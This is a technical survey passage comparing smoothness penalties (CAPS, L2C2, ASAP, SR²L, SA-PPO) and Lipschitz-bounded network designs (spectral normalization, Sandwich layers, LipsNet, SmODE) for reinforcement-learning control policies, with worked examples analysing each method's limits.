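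Here $D$ measures how far apart the actions are, usually by their squared distance, and $\lambda_S$ is the penalty's weight. The published methods differ mainly in how they choose $\tilde{s}$, which determines which slopes of the policy the penalty can reduce.

### A random state nearby

CAPS draws the similar state from a normal distribution centered on the visited one:

$$L_S = \|\pi(s)-\pi(\tilde{s})\|, \qquad \tilde{s} \sim \mathcal{N}(s,\sigma^2 I).$$

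Mysore and colleagues base the standard deviation $\sigma$ on the measurement noise they expect, so the penalty covers shifts about as large as those from sensor noise. The penalty requires one extra pass through the policy network per state.

For a small shift $\delta$, the action changes by about $J\delta$, where $J$ is the Jacobian. If the distance is squared, the coordinates of a Gaussian shift contribute independently and the average is

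$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J\delta\|^2 = \sigma^2\,\|J\|_F^2.$$

The squared Frobenius norm $\|J\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian, so every slope adds to the penalty, including slopes in directions the machine never moves. The earlier policy has slopes 0.1 and 10, and its machine moves only along the first input. With $\sigma=0.1$ the penalty is $0.01 \times (0.01+100)$, or about 1, and nearly all of it comes from the slope along the second input, which would not add to a temporal penalty.

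The same breadth hurts performance when the task needs the action to change sharply between similar states. Ahn and colleagues trained policies with only the temporal or only the spatial term of CAPS and compared their returns on Hopper and Walker at matched smoothness scores. The returns were similar under moderate smoothing, but the temporal term preserved substantially more return under stronger smoothing. Mysore's group saw a similar effect when they trained drone controllers in simulation. The tracking error was 16.7 degrees per second with the spatial term alone, 11.4 with the temporal term alone, and 9.3 with both. But the spatial term alone gave a lower smoothness score than the temporal term alone, and adding the temporal term left that score unchanged.

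### A neighborhood the size of one step

A normal distribution has no edge, so some draws land far from $s$, where a different action may be right. Kobayashi (2022), in *L2C2*, objects that CAPS can flatten the whole policy unless the designer tunes $\sigma$ for each task. L2C2, which stands for a local Lipschitz continuity constraint, instead takes its scale from the machine's own movement. If the next state is $s'$, coordinate $i$ of the similar state is

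$$\tilde{s}_i = s_i + u_i\,(s'_i - s_i),$$

with each $u_i$ drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 in Kobayashi's experiments. The similar state thus lies in a box around $s$ with $s'$ at one corner. When the machine moves fast, the box is large.

The loss also compares estimates of future reward. L2C2 works with a value function $V(s)$, a critic that rates states without taking an action as input, and adds

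$$\frac{\lambda}{\max_i |u_i| + \kappa}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\int\!\Big(\sqrt{\pi(a|s)}-\sqrt{\pi(a|\tilde{s})}\Big)^2 da \;+\; \tfrac{\beta}{2}\big(V(s)-V(\tilde{s})\big)^2\right].$$

The integral is the squared Hellinger distance between the two action distributions. For Gaussian policies with the same spread $\sigma_a$, it equals $1-\exp(-\|\Delta\mu\|^2/8\sigma_a^2)$, where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the mean actions. It is approximately proportional to $\|\Delta\mu\|^2$ when the difference is small but never exceeds 1, so its gradient shrinks toward zero when the actions are very different. The second term is there because a value estimate that changes sharply between similar states makes the training signal noisy.

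The fraction in front weakens the penalty with distance from $s$. With Kobayashi's settings, $\lambda$ and $\kappa$ are both about 0.0101, which gives a weight of 1 at the center of the box and 0.01 at its edge. Kobayashi presents this as strong smoothing close to $s$ and weak smoothing farther out. But when the observation has many dimensions, the largest $|u_i|$ is almost always close to 1. With ten dimensions, every $|u_i|$ is below 0.5 in only about one draw in a thousand, so the weight hardly ever exceeds 0.02.

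A second weakness is that the penalty does not measure the policy's slope along a coordinate that stays the same from $s$ to $s'$, because the box has no width there. For the policy with slopes 0.1 and 10, a noiseless step of 0.1 along the first input gives an average squared action difference of only 0.00003, and the second slope has no effect on it. Kobayashi trained with noisy observations, which give the box some width in every direction.

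The experiments covered four simulated tasks with 18 training runs each. L2C2 matched or exceeded the unpenalized controller's return on all four, with the largest gain on Hopper (2092 against 1562). The smoothing was mild. The average change between successive actions fell from 0.635 to 0.531 on Ant and from 0.132 to 0.096 on Reacher. It rose slightly on Hopper, which Kobayashi attributes to the policy having learned a different and better way of moving. CAPS failed on every task. On Ant, its actions were nearly constant and its return was 911, compared with 2724 without a penalty. But Kobayashi took the CAPS settings from its published code, including $\sigma=0.2$, while the simulated sensor noise was 0.01 or 0.001. Under Mysore's rule, $\sigma$ would have been much smaller. The failure illustrates how much CAPS depends on tuning, but it is only weak evidence that a Gaussian neighborhood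 can't work.

Removing the value term by setting $\beta=0$ made little difference to any of the four returns. Kobayashi suggests that other parts of the algorithm, such as averaging several value estimates, had already steadied the training signal.

### States with a common predecessor

CAPS and L2C2 both invent states, and some of these may be physically impossible, such as a joint speed that does not fit the joint's position. Kwak and Hwang avoid this with ASAP, the method of *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*. They call two states similar if both could have followed the same previous state $s_{t-1}$. The underlying loss compares the action at $s_t$ with the average action over all such states:

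$$\Big\|\pi(s_t) - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{s}\sim P(\cdot|s_{t-1})}\,\pi(\tilde{s})\Big\|^2.$$

Averaged over $s_t$, this is the variance of the next action given the previous state. It equals half the mean squared difference between the actions in two similar states, by the identity used in the CATS proof. The similar states share a successor in CATS and a predecessor in ASAP.

A controller never visits exactly the same state often enough to compute the average directly. Kwak and Hwang therefore add a second output to the policy network, a predictor $\pi_P(s_{t-1})$ that guesses the next action from the previous state. Two losses tie it to the policy:

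$$L_S = \|\pi(s_t)-\text{sg}[\pi_P(s_{t-1})]\|^2, \qquad L_P = \|\pi_P(s_{t-1})-\text{sg}[\pi(s_t)]\|^2.$$

The stop-gradient operator, sg, makes the update treat the bracketed quantity as a constant. $L_P$ trains the predictor to match the policy, and $L_S$ pulls the policy toward the prediction. Separating the two losses lets the designer weight them independently, with $\lambda_P$ and $\lambda_S$. The predictor and the policy both change during training, and the researchers warn that training the predictor to match a changing policy can lower the return.

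ASAP adds a second-difference penalty with its own weight $\lambda_T$. If $z_t$ is the second difference of the actions and $m_t$ their net displacement over the same two steps, the penalty is

$$L_T = \left\|\frac{z_t}{\tanh(m_t)+\kappa}\right\|^2,$$

where $\kappa$ is again a small constant. Kwak and Hwang credit this term to Grad-CAPS, but they divide where the final version of that method multiplies by a bounded factor, so a perfect zigzag incurs an enormous penalty.

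Kwak and Hwang prove that ASAP's neighborhoods are bounded. If random disturbances to the motion never exceed $\sigma_\xi$, and the next state moves by at most $K_\xi$ times a change in the disturbance, then two similar states lie at most $2K_\xi\sigma_\xi$ apart. This result holds the previous action fixed, but the predictor does not receive that action, so in practice exploration noise widens the neighborhood too. Without any randomness, only one state can follow $s_{t-1}$, so a perfect predictor makes $L_S$ zero no matter how steep the policy is. ASAP smooths only across the scatter that occurs in training, and someone who falsifies a sensor can choose a shift outside that scatter.

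Kwak and Hwang compared the three choices of similar state by keeping the second-difference penalty and changing only the spatial term. Each cell gives PPO's return, then its smoothness score.

| Spatial term | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2963 / 0.241 | 2659 / 0.541 |
| CAPS | 2264 / 0.201 | 2303 / 0.467 |
| L2C2 | 2925 / 0.227 | 2500 / 0.519 |
| ASAP | 2691 / 0.179 | 3128 / 0.345 |

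ASAP gave the smoothest actions on both tasks, and L2C2 made little difference. The returns are less conclusive because their standard deviations range from about 700 to 1200. On Hopper, ASAP's return was lower than the return without a spatial term, and Kwak and Hwang suspect that ASAP smooths actions too much where the robot has to react quickly.

### The worst state within a radius

Shen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*, leave nothing to chance in the choice of $\tilde{s}$. Their method, SR²L (Smooth Regularized Reinforcement Learning), looks for the state within distance $\varepsilon$ at which the action differs most:

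$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_s \max_{\|\tilde{s}-s\|\le\varepsilon} \|\pi_\theta(s)-\pi_\theta(\tilde{s})\|^2.$$

No formula gives this maximum for a neural network, so every policy update contains a small search. With DDPG it runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of states from the replay buffer and update the critic as usual.
2. For each state $s$, choose a random starting shift $\delta$. The start has to be random because at $\delta=0$ the two actions coincide. The squared difference is then at its minimum, its gradient is zero, and the search would never leave.
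3. Compute the gradient of $\|\pi(s)-\pi(s+\delta)\|^2$ with respect to $\delta$, keeping the network's weights fixed, and move $\delta$ a step in that direction.
4. If $\delta$ has become longer than $\varepsilon$, project it back onto the ball of radius $\varepsilon$. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there have been ten steps, each with step size $0.2\varepsilon$.
5. Fix $\tilde{s}=s+\delta$ and update the policy's weights to raise the critic's estimate and lower $\lambda_S\|\pi(s)-\pi(\tilde{s})\|^2$.

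For a linear policy with one action, slopes 3 and 4, and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the steepest direction is $(3,4)$, with slope 5, so the worst shift changes the action by 0.5. The search might start at $\delta=(0.02,\,0.01)$, where the action changes by 0.1. Each step adds $0.02$ times the gradient, and the first two steps double the change to 0.2 and then 0.4. The third step leaves the ball, and projection brings the shift back to about $(0.065,\,0.076)$. This shift changes the action by 0.499, so the search has nearly reached the maximum after three of its ten steps.

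With a smaller radius, the same rule finds a "worst" state that is hardly worse than the random start. If $\varepsilon=0.001$, each step enlarges the change by 1 percent, and all ten together enlarge it by about 10 percent. Shen's group tried values of $\varepsilon$ from 0.00001 to 0.1, and their algorithm multiplies the step size by the raw gradient. Scaling the gradient to length 1 would solve the problem, because ten steps of $0.2\varepsilon$ could then cross the whole ball.

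Shen and colleagues also applied the method to TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization), a predecessor of PPO that limits each policy update more strictly. TRPO's policies are Gaussian, and the penalty becomes $\|\mu(s)-\mu(\tilde{s})\|^2/\sigma_a^2$, where $\mu$ is the mean action. The spread $\sigma_a$ is learned, so training can reduce this penalty by making the actions more random as well as by smoothing the policy.

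Another variant smooths the critic. It searches for the state at which the critic's rating of the same action changes most, and adds

$$\lambda_S \max_{\|\tilde{s}-s\|\le\varepsilon}\big(Q(s,a)-Q(\tilde{s},a)\big)^2$$

to the critic's loss. The policy then learns from the smoother critic without a penalty of its own. This is a rather indirect route. Suppose $Q(s,a)=-(a-ks)^2$, so that the best action is $ks$ and the policy's slope should be $k$. Shifting the state by $\delta$ while holding the action at its best value changes $Q$ by only $k^2\delta^2$. For $k=1$ and $\delta=0.1$, the squared change is 0.0001, while the penalty on the policy itself would be 0.01. The critic's penalty acts more strongly on actions away from the peak, which exploration supplies.

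SR²L was designed mainly to learn from less data. Shen and colleagues argue that physical systems change smoothly from state to state, so good policies should be smooth too, and excluding non-smooth policies leaves fewer to search. The bang-bang results of Seyde's group suggest that good policies need not always be smooth. Still, TRPO with the penalty reached a higher mean return than plain TRPO on all four tasks shown (Swimmer, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant). Mysore and colleagues point out that Shen's group did not measure whether the policies were smoother.

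### Average shifts and worst shifts

An average over random shifts and a search for the worst one are closer relatives than they look. The worst shift of length $\varepsilon$ changes the action by $\varepsilon\|J\|_2$ to first order, where $\|J\|_2$ is the local Lipschitz constant. It can never exceed the Frobenius norm:

$$\|J\|_2 \le \|J\|_F.$$

Reducing the average squared change, $\sigma^2\|J\|_F^2$, therefore also lowers an upper bound on the worst change. For a policy with one-dimensional actions, the Frobenius and spectral norms of $J$ are equal.

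However, the penalties differ greatly in size. Suppose a linear policy has one action and 111 inputs, as in some versions of the simulated Ant. The worst shift points exactly along the vector of slopes. A random shift of the same length is spread over all 111 directions, so little of it lies along that vector, and it typically moves the action $\sqrt{111}\approx 10.5$ times less. Having several actions can narrow the gap. With eight actions that are equally sensitive, each to a direction perpendicular to the others, the factor falls to $\sqrt{111/8}\approx 3.7$.

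The first consequence is that a designer has to convert a penalty weight before copying it between a method that uses random shifts and one that uses worst-case shifts. With squared distances and one action, random shifts need 111 times the weight to penalize the linear policy as much as worst-case shifts of the same length. With the unsquared distance of the original CAPS, the factor is about 13. The length of a random shift is also easy to misjudge, because a Gaussian draw with $\sigma=0.1$ in each of 111 coordinates is about 1.05 long. With squared distances and the same weight, random shifts with $\sigma=0.1$ and worst-case shifts with $\varepsilon=0.1$ penalize the linear policy equally, although the random shifts are about ten times as long.

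The equivalence also assumes that the budget limits the Euclidean length of the shift. If an attacker can instead change every reading by up to $\varepsilon$, the effects of all the slopes add up, as in the earlier example with 100 sensors. The Gaussian penalty, whatever its weight, is the same for a policy with slope 1 on one sensor and a policy with slope 0.095 on each of 111 sensors, but this attacker can move the second policy's action 10.5 times as far. SR²L distinguishes between the two policies if the designer lets it search all the shifts available to the attacker.

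Larger shifts also break the equivalence, because the Jacobian at $s$ no longer describes how the policy behaves at $\tilde{s}$. For example, a policy might be nearly flat around $s$ but jump from −1 to 1 once the observation has moved by 0.5 in one particular direction. A worst-case search with radius 1 should cross the jump and find a squared change of 4. Gaussian shifts of typical length 1 cross it in fewer than one draw in ten million, so the penalty computed from them stays close to zero at any weight. Random draws begin to flatten the jump only in states much closer to it.

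A gradient search can also miss a damaging shift. If the policy is perfectly flat up to the switch, the gradient is zero and the search stays at its random start. Ten steps of gradient ascent give a lower bound on the true maximum, so a small SR²L penalty does not prove that no damaging shift exists.

### The same penalty in training against attacks

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, set out to protect policies from falsified observations. Their method for PPO, called SA-PPO (SA for state-adversarial), adds a penalty that for a Gaussian policy with spread $\sigma_a$ in every action reads

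$$\mathbb{E}_s \max_{\|\tilde{s}-s\|\le\varepsilon} \frac{\|\mu(s)-\mu(\tilde{s})\|^2}{2\sigma_a^2}.$$

This is the SR²L penalty for TRPO, apart from a factor of two that the weight absorbs. Zhang and colleagues derive it from a bound on how much an attacker can reduce the return. To maximize the action change, they use either gradient steps with added noise or a convex relaxation, which gives an upper bound on the change and so never underestimates it.

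A defender sets $\varepsilon$ to the attacker's budget, whereas Shen's group chose $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda_S$ by grid search. They treated robustness as a side benefit, though they did test it under attack. An SR²L policy tuned for return may therefore have had little training on shifts as large as an attacker's.

Kobayashi distinguishes L2C2 from this line of work by whether the true state is known during training. In the state-adversarial setting, the policy trains in an ideal environment where the true state is known and an adversary adds the error. The designer then hopes that the real noise after deployment falls within the range the adversary covered. L2C2 and CAPS learn from observations that already contain noise, which Kobayashi considers more realistic.

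That is a difference in training conditions more than in the penalty. The worst-case search can center its ball on a noisy reading, and if the reading is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the true state still lies inside the ball. Kobayashi's derivation starts from a limit on the steepest change within the neighborhood, then replaces it with an average because finding the maximum takes too much computation. The paper mentions an adversarial choice of $\tilde{s}$ as a possible improvement that would require more computation during training.

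## Networks with a limited Lipschitz constant

A designer can build a network whose Lipschitz constant stays within a chosen limit, whatever weights training finds. Smoothness penalties do not guarantee such a limit, because they flatten the policy only around the states that training samples, and even a worst-case search can miss a place where the action changes sharply. If the policy's global Lipschitz constant is at most $L$, an error of length $\varepsilon$ in the observation shifts the action by at most $L\varepsilon$, in every state and every direction. With $L=4$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the action moves by at most 0.4.

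The hard part is finding the constant. A standard policy network alternates linear layers with an activation function $\phi$:

$$\pi(o) = W_n\,\phi\big(W_{n-1}\cdots\phi(W_1 o + b_1)\cdots + b_{n-1}\big) + b_n.$$

The common ReLU activation replaces negative numbers with zero, so each unit has slope 1 when it is on and slope 0 when it is off. The network is therefore linear within each of many small regions of the observation space, and its Jacobian changes only from one region to the next. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (2020) shows that the Lipschitz constant equals the largest Jacobian norm over the whole domain. Finding that maximum by checking every region is impractical, because a hundred units have up to $2^{100}$ on-off patterns. Wang and Manchester (2023) point out in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* that the exact calculation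 is NP-hard even for two layers, so no known algorithm is fast on every network. Practical methods instead compute an upper bound and hold it at $L$.

### Spectral normalization

The largest singular value of a matrix, written $\|W\|$, is the most by which the matrix can stretch a vector. It is also the Lipschitz constant of the linear layer with those weights. ReLU and tanh never enlarge a difference between two inputs, so the stretching factors of the layers multiply to a bound on the whole network:

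$$\mathrm{Lip}(\pi) \le \|W_n\|\,\|W_{n-1}\|\cdots\|W_1\|.$$

Spectral normalization divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value. Each matrix then has a largest singular value of 1, and multiplying the network's output by $L$ gives a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$. The method comes from work on image-generating networks. In reinforcement learning, *Towards Deeper Deep Reinforcement Learning with Spectral Normalization* (2021) uses it to limit the gradients that the critic passes to the policy, which stabilizes the training of large networks. Smooth control requires limiting the policy itself. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) normalizes every layer of a humanoid robot's policy and multiplies the last layer by a coefficient that the designer chooses.

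Computing all the singular values at every training update would be slow. Power iteration estimates the largest one by multiplying a vector by $W^T$ and then by $W$, rescaling it to length 1 after each multiplication. For the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(1, 0.1)$ and the starting vector $(0.6, 0.8)$, one round gives an estimate of 0.991, and the true value is 1. The humanoid study found one round per update accurate enough. Any error makes the estimate too low, so the normalized matrix can have a norm slightly above 1. A strict certificate therefore requires computing the norm exactly after training.

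The bound is valid but often loose. For example, the layers $\mathrm{diag}(1, 0.1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(0.1, 1)$, applied in sequence without biases, each have a largest singular value of 1, so the product bound is 1. But each layer multiplies by 0.1 the coordinate that the other leaves unchanged, so together they multiply every input by 0.1. The true Lipschitz constant is therefore 0.1, even with a ReLU between them. The bound would be exact only if the direction one layer stretches most were also the one the next layer stretches most.

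A loose bound makes the policy flatter than the designer intended. If the designer sets $L=1$ and training produces these two matrices, the policy's slope is only a tenth of the limit. Raising $L$ to 10 would give this network a slope of 1, but the certificate would then guarantee only that the slope is at most 10.

*The coupling effect of Lipschitz regularization in deep neural networks* (2019) raises a second objection, that limiting each layer separately is stricter than limiting the product. With one hidden unit, weights of 4 and 0.25 have a product of 1, yet a limit of 1 on each layer excludes them. For ReLU networks, the stricter limit rules out no functions in principle, because multiplying one layer's weights and biases by a positive number and dividing the next layer's weights by it leaves the function unchanged. It does rule out some functions for tanh networks, because scaling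 the input of a tanh changes its shape.

*On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* tested spectrally normalized policies on the video game Pong. With a Lipschitz limit of 20 or less, the policies never learned to win, even on clean images. With higher limits they won, but they learned very slowly. When the certified limit was small, gradient searches for the steepest slope found values far below it, which suggests that the looseness of the limit held these policies back.

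### Cayley and Sandwich layers

If no layer shrinks any direction, the waste in the diagonal example cannot occur. An orthogonal matrix, such as a rotation, has singular values that all equal 1. Gradient training would normally destroy this property, so a Cayley layer trains a different, unrestricted matrix $P$ and computes the weights from it:

$$A = P - P^T, \qquad W = (I-A)(I+A)^{-1}.$$

Because $A^T=-A$, the matrix $W$ satisfies $W^TW=I$ for every $P$. For instance, if $P$ is a 2-by-2 matrix with a 1 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere, $W$ is a rotation by 90 degrees. Non-square layers use a variant with orthonormal rows or columns.

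A chain of square Cayley layers without activations would have a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, so the linear parts no longer add any slack. The guarantee for the full network is the same as before, a constant of at most $L$. The remaining slack comes from the activations, as a small controller shows:

$$\pi(o) = \mathrm{ReLU}(o+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(o).$$

This policy outputs 0 below $o=-1$, rises to 1 at $o=0$ and stays there, so its steepest slope is 1. Its weight matrices are the column $(1,1)$ and the row $(1,-1)$. Each has norm $\sqrt2$, so the product of the norms gives an upper bound of 2 on the slope. With $L=1$, either spectral normalization or a Cayley layer would limit a ramp of this form to a slope of one half.

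Wang and Manchester's Sandwich layer avoids this loss by bounding the weights and the activation together:

$$g(x) = \sqrt2\,A^T\Psi\,\phi\big(\sqrt2\,\Psi^{-1}Bx + b\big).$$

A Cayley transform ensures that the matrix formed by placing $A$ and $B$ side by side has orthonormal rows. $\Psi$ is diagonal with positive entries, and it stretches or compresses each unit's activation curve without changing its maximum slope.

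A short calculation shows that the layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Let the diagonal matrix $D$ hold the units' current slopes, which lie between 0 and 1. Diagonal matrices commute, so $\Psi$ cancels and the layer's Jacobian is $2A^TDB$. For any unit vectors $u$ and $v$, write $p=Au$ and $q=Bv$. Then

$$u^T(2A^TDB)\,v = 2\sum_i D_{ii}\,p_i q_i \le \tfrac12\sum_i (p_i+q_i)^2 = \tfrac12\|Au+Bv\|^2 \le 1.$$

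The first inequality holds because $4p_iq_i$ never exceeds $(p_i+q_i)^2$. The second holds because a matrix with orthonormal rows cannot lengthen a vector, and the vector formed by stacking $u$ and $v$ has squared length 2.

A stack of Sandwich layers with a factor of $\sqrt L$ at each end has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$. The most accurate Lipschitz bound that a computer can find in reasonable time comes from a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimization over matrices. For the ramp, this bound is exactly 1, and for the two diagonal matrices it is 0.1. Wang and Manchester prove that Sandwich layers can express a network if and only if its bound is at most $L$. Sandwich layers satisfy this condition automatically, whereas earlier methods had to enforce it during training with projections or barrier terms, which became a bottleneck at around 1,000 units.

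Even so, the semidefinite bound can exceed the true constant. It allows each unit any slope between 0 and 1, independently of the others. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(o)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-o)$, which equals $o$ and so has a constant of 1, it gives 2, because it does not account for the fact that only one of the two units can be on at a time.

Sandwich layers lose little on clean observations if $L$ is not too low. In *On Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Barbara, Wang and Manchester report that a pendulum policy with $L=4$ scored −157, compared with −153 for an unrestricted network. The best policy for this task has sharp switches, and performance suffered at $L=3$. In their Pong experiments, Sandwich policies played poorly only when $L$ was as low as 5. They also found Sandwich policies harder to attack than unrestricted ones.

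### LipsNet

One global limit applies to every state, although a pendulum needs sharp reactions near the top and hardly anywhere else. Song and colleagues designed LipsNet to let the limit vary. They leave the weights unrestricted and divide the network's output by its own steepness, a step they call Multi-dimensional Gradient Normalization. If $f$ is an ordinary network with Jacobian $J_f(x)$, the policy is

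$$\pi(x) = K(x)\,\frac{f(x)}{\|J_f(x)\| + \kappa},$$

where $\kappa$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. $K$ can be a single trainable number or, in the adaptive version, the positive output $K(x)$ of a second network. A penalty on $K(x)^2$ in the training loss pushes the limit down wherever the task doesn't need a steep response.

To choose an action, LipsNet runs $f$ forward, computes its Jacobian at the current observation, and then scales the output. Standard automatic differentiation computes the Jacobian with one backward pass for each action dimension, so a robot with eight motors needs eight backward passes for every command. Training takes even more computation, because the update differentiates the Jacobian with respect to the weights.

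The guarantee requires piecewise linear activations such as ReLU. Within one linear region $J_f$ is constant, so for a fixed $K$ the policy's Jacobian is

$$K\,\frac{J_f}{\|J_f\|+\kappa},$$

and its norm is below $K$. With a smooth activation such as tanh, the divisor itself varies with $x$. Its derivative adds a term proportional to $f(x)$, which $K$ does not limit.

Even for ReLU, the argument applies only inside each region. Take $f(o)=1+o+\mathrm{ReLU}(o)$, which has slope 1 below zero and slope 2 above it, and let $K=1$ with a negligible $\kappa$. The normalized output is $1+o$ below zero and $0.5+o$ above it. Both pieces have slope 1, but the output drops from 1 to 0.5 at the border. The normalized network therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant across the border, even though the original network was continuous there. In a wide network, a single unit usually contributes little to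 the Jacobian, so the jumps should be much smaller, but the formula alone does not rule out large ones.

The adaptive $K(x)$ weakens the guarantee further. Differentiating the product within a linear region gives

$$\frac{K(x)\,J_f + f(x)\,\nabla K(x)^T}{\|J_f\|+\kappa}.$$

The second term is large where $K$ changes quickly and $f$ is far from zero. For example, if $f(o)=o+10$, $K(0)=1$ and $K$ has a slope of 0.5 at zero, the policy's slope there is $1 + 10\times0.5 = 6$, six times the supposed local limit. $K(x)$ is therefore a good guide to local steepness only where it varies slowly.

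Even if $K$ equaled the local Lipschitz constant everywhere, a global bound would still require the maximum of $K$ over all possible observations, and $K$ is the output of a neural network with no built-in upper limit. Checking recorded states gives only a lower bound on that maximum, and a falsified observation can lie well outside those states. A designer could cap $K$, for example with a sigmoid, but this would bring back a fixed limit and would not remove the derivative term or the jumps.

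*Robust Locomotion Policy with Adaptive Lipschitz Constraint for Legged Robots* uses the same normalization on a four-legged robot, with a separate network that adjusts the Lipschitz constant to the robot's surroundings.

### LipsNet++

Lowering a policy's slope reduces its response to noise and to real motion by the same factor. If a task needs a steep policy, noise in the observations still affects the actions. LipsNet++, by Song and colleagues, addresses noise and steepness separately by filtering the observations and then passing them to a smooth controller.

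The filter works on the last $N$ observations:

1. A Fourier transform splits the recorded readings into frequency components.
2. The layer multiplies the components by the entries of a trainable matrix $H$.
3. The inverse transform turns the result back into readings, and the controller receives these in place of the raw ones.

A penalty on the size of $H$ pushes its entries toward zero, so only frequencies that help the controller earn reward remain, and nobody has to choose a cutoff frequency by hand.

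The controller is an ordinary network whose training loss includes the norm of its Jacobian. *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty* (2024) gives the general form of such a penalty for a network $f$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} = \mathcal{L} + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x f(x)\|.$$

Unlike LipsNet, this controller needs no Jacobian at run time, and its activations only have to be differentiable. However, it lacks LipsNet's built-in limit. *FlipNet* (2025), an anonymous submission with the same two components, presents a proof that the Jacobian norm approximates the Lipschitz constant. This can justify the penalty near the states in the training batch, but it doesn't bound the slope elsewhere.

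All three steps of the filter are linear, so each filtered reading is a weighted sum of the readings in the window. With equal weights and $N=10$, independent sensor errors shrink to 32 percent of their original size. But for a quantity that changes steadily, the average equals its value four and a half steps ago, a delay of 45 milliseconds at 100 commands per second. Weights that fit a straight line to the ten readings and take its end point avoid this lag on steady motion, but they leave 59 percent of the noise and overshoot when the motion turns. Training can adjust the weights to balance noise against lag and overshoot, but it cannot reduce noise without introducing some error of this kind.

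Delay can itself cause oscillation. In the one-number tracking problem, the ideal policy applies the whole observed error as its action. If it receives each error one step late, the error follows

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - e_{t-1}.$$

If the error starts at 0.3, it cycles through 0.3, 0.3, 0, −0.3, −0.3, 0 forever. The delayed controller needs a gain below 1 for the error to settle.

Memory is a smaller concern, since a ten-step window over 111 sensors holds 1,110 numbers. Each training sample needs $N$ consecutive observations, so a replay buffer of isolated transitions is not enough, and the first steps of an episode need padding.

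The filter also separates signals only by frequency. It can suppress flickering sensor errors, but it can't distinguish an adversary's slow shift in a reading from real motion.

### SmODE

LipsNet++ filters the observations before they reach the controller. SmODE (Smooth ODE), a network from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ODE-Based Smoothing Neural Network for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, puts filters inside it instead. ODE stands for ordinary differential equation. A basic low-pass filter has an internal value $x$ that moves toward its input $u$ at a speed set by a time constant $\tau$:

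$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{u-x}{\tau}.$$

A large $\tau$ removes more noise but makes the response slower. Wang and colleagues turn this filter into a neuron with two changes:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f\cdot(g-x).$$

The positive function $f$ replaces $1/\tau$ and depends on the neuron's inputs, so the neuron can filter heavily in some situations and respond quickly in others. The target $g=\tanh(h)$, where $h$ is the output of a small network, replaces the raw input and stays between −1 and 1.

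For each action the network runs six steps of a numerical solver. Apart from a constant leak term, each step sets

$$x_{\text{new}} = \frac{x + c\,g}{1+c},$$

where $c$ is $f$ times the length of the step. If $c=0.25$ and the target stays fixed, the neuron covers 74 percent of the distance to it within one control step. With $c=0.05$ it covers only 25 percent, and it needs eight control steps to get nine tenths of the way.

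Three layers of these neurons sit between an ordinary input network and a linear output layer with spectral normalization. The training loss includes a penalty on $f$ that makes the filtering heavier and a penalty on $h^2$ that narrows the range of the targets.

Wang and colleagues prove that a neuron's value stays within the range spanned by zero and its targets, and that its rate of change is at most $2fM$, where $M$ is the largest size of the target. Their proofs omit the leak term. The bound is weak unless the two penalties make $f$ and $h$ small. For a neuron with one incoming connection, the permitted weights allow an $f$ of nearly 2.5, so with $M=1$ the rate could reach almost 5 per unit of time, although the neuron's whole range is only 2 wide.

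The theorem also concerns change over time, not the Lipschitz constant with respect to the observation. Both $h$ and the input network are ordinary networks, and the design does not limit how sharply they react to a small change in their inputs. Heavy filtering does limit how far a single false reading can move the action before the next reading arrives, but a lasting error has time to pass through the filter.

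In an ablation on a simple linear control problem, both penalties made the actions smoother and raised the return under noise, and the penalty on $h^2$ had the more noticeable effect. Spectral normalization of the output layer contributed little, lowering the average action change under mild noise from 0.80 to 0.73 on Walker and from 0.48 to 0.45 on Humanoid. The Walker figures are somewhat uncertain because the main comparison reports 0.94 for what appears to be the same network with the same return.

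Training takes two to three times as long as for an ordinary network. Wang and colleagues also start the neurons at zero during training, whereas an operating controller carries their values over from the previous step. The updates therefore optimize a slightly different policy from the one the controller runs.

### A gradient penalty for humanoid robots

In *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2025), Zixuan Chen and colleagues leave the network unchanged. They subtract a penalty on how sharply the probability of an action depends on the state from the training objective:

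$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_s \log \pi(a|s)\|^2.$$

The name of the method suggests a hard constraint, but this is a soft penalty, and a closer look shows that it belongs with the spatial penalties. For a Gaussian policy with mean action $\mu(s)$, Jacobian $J$ of that mean, and a fixed spread $\sigma_a$ in every action,

$$\nabla_s\log\pi(a|s) = \frac{J^T(a-\mu(s))}{\sigma_a^2}.$$

Averaging the squared length over the actions that the policy samples gives

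$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_s\log\pi(a|s)\|^2 = \frac{\|J\|_F^2}{\sigma_a^2}.$$

For small shifts, the squared version of the spatial penalty in CAPS also reduces to $\|J\|_F^2$ times a constant, so the gradient penalty has nearly the same effect without sampling nearby states. If the spread of the action distribution is trainable, the policy can also lower the penalty by acting more randomly, as with the penalty that Shen's group used for TRPO.

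The log-probability is a single number, so one backward pass gives its gradient, however many motors the robot has. The update must then differentiate that gradient with respect to the weights, which takes extra time and memory. At run time, the policy takes no more time or memory than an ordinary network.

A single sample gives a noisy measurement of the slope. When the sampled action equals the mean, the penalty is zero no matter how steep the policy is. Xie and colleagues compared this method with their own, which avoids the sampling noise by penalizing the Jacobian of the action directly.

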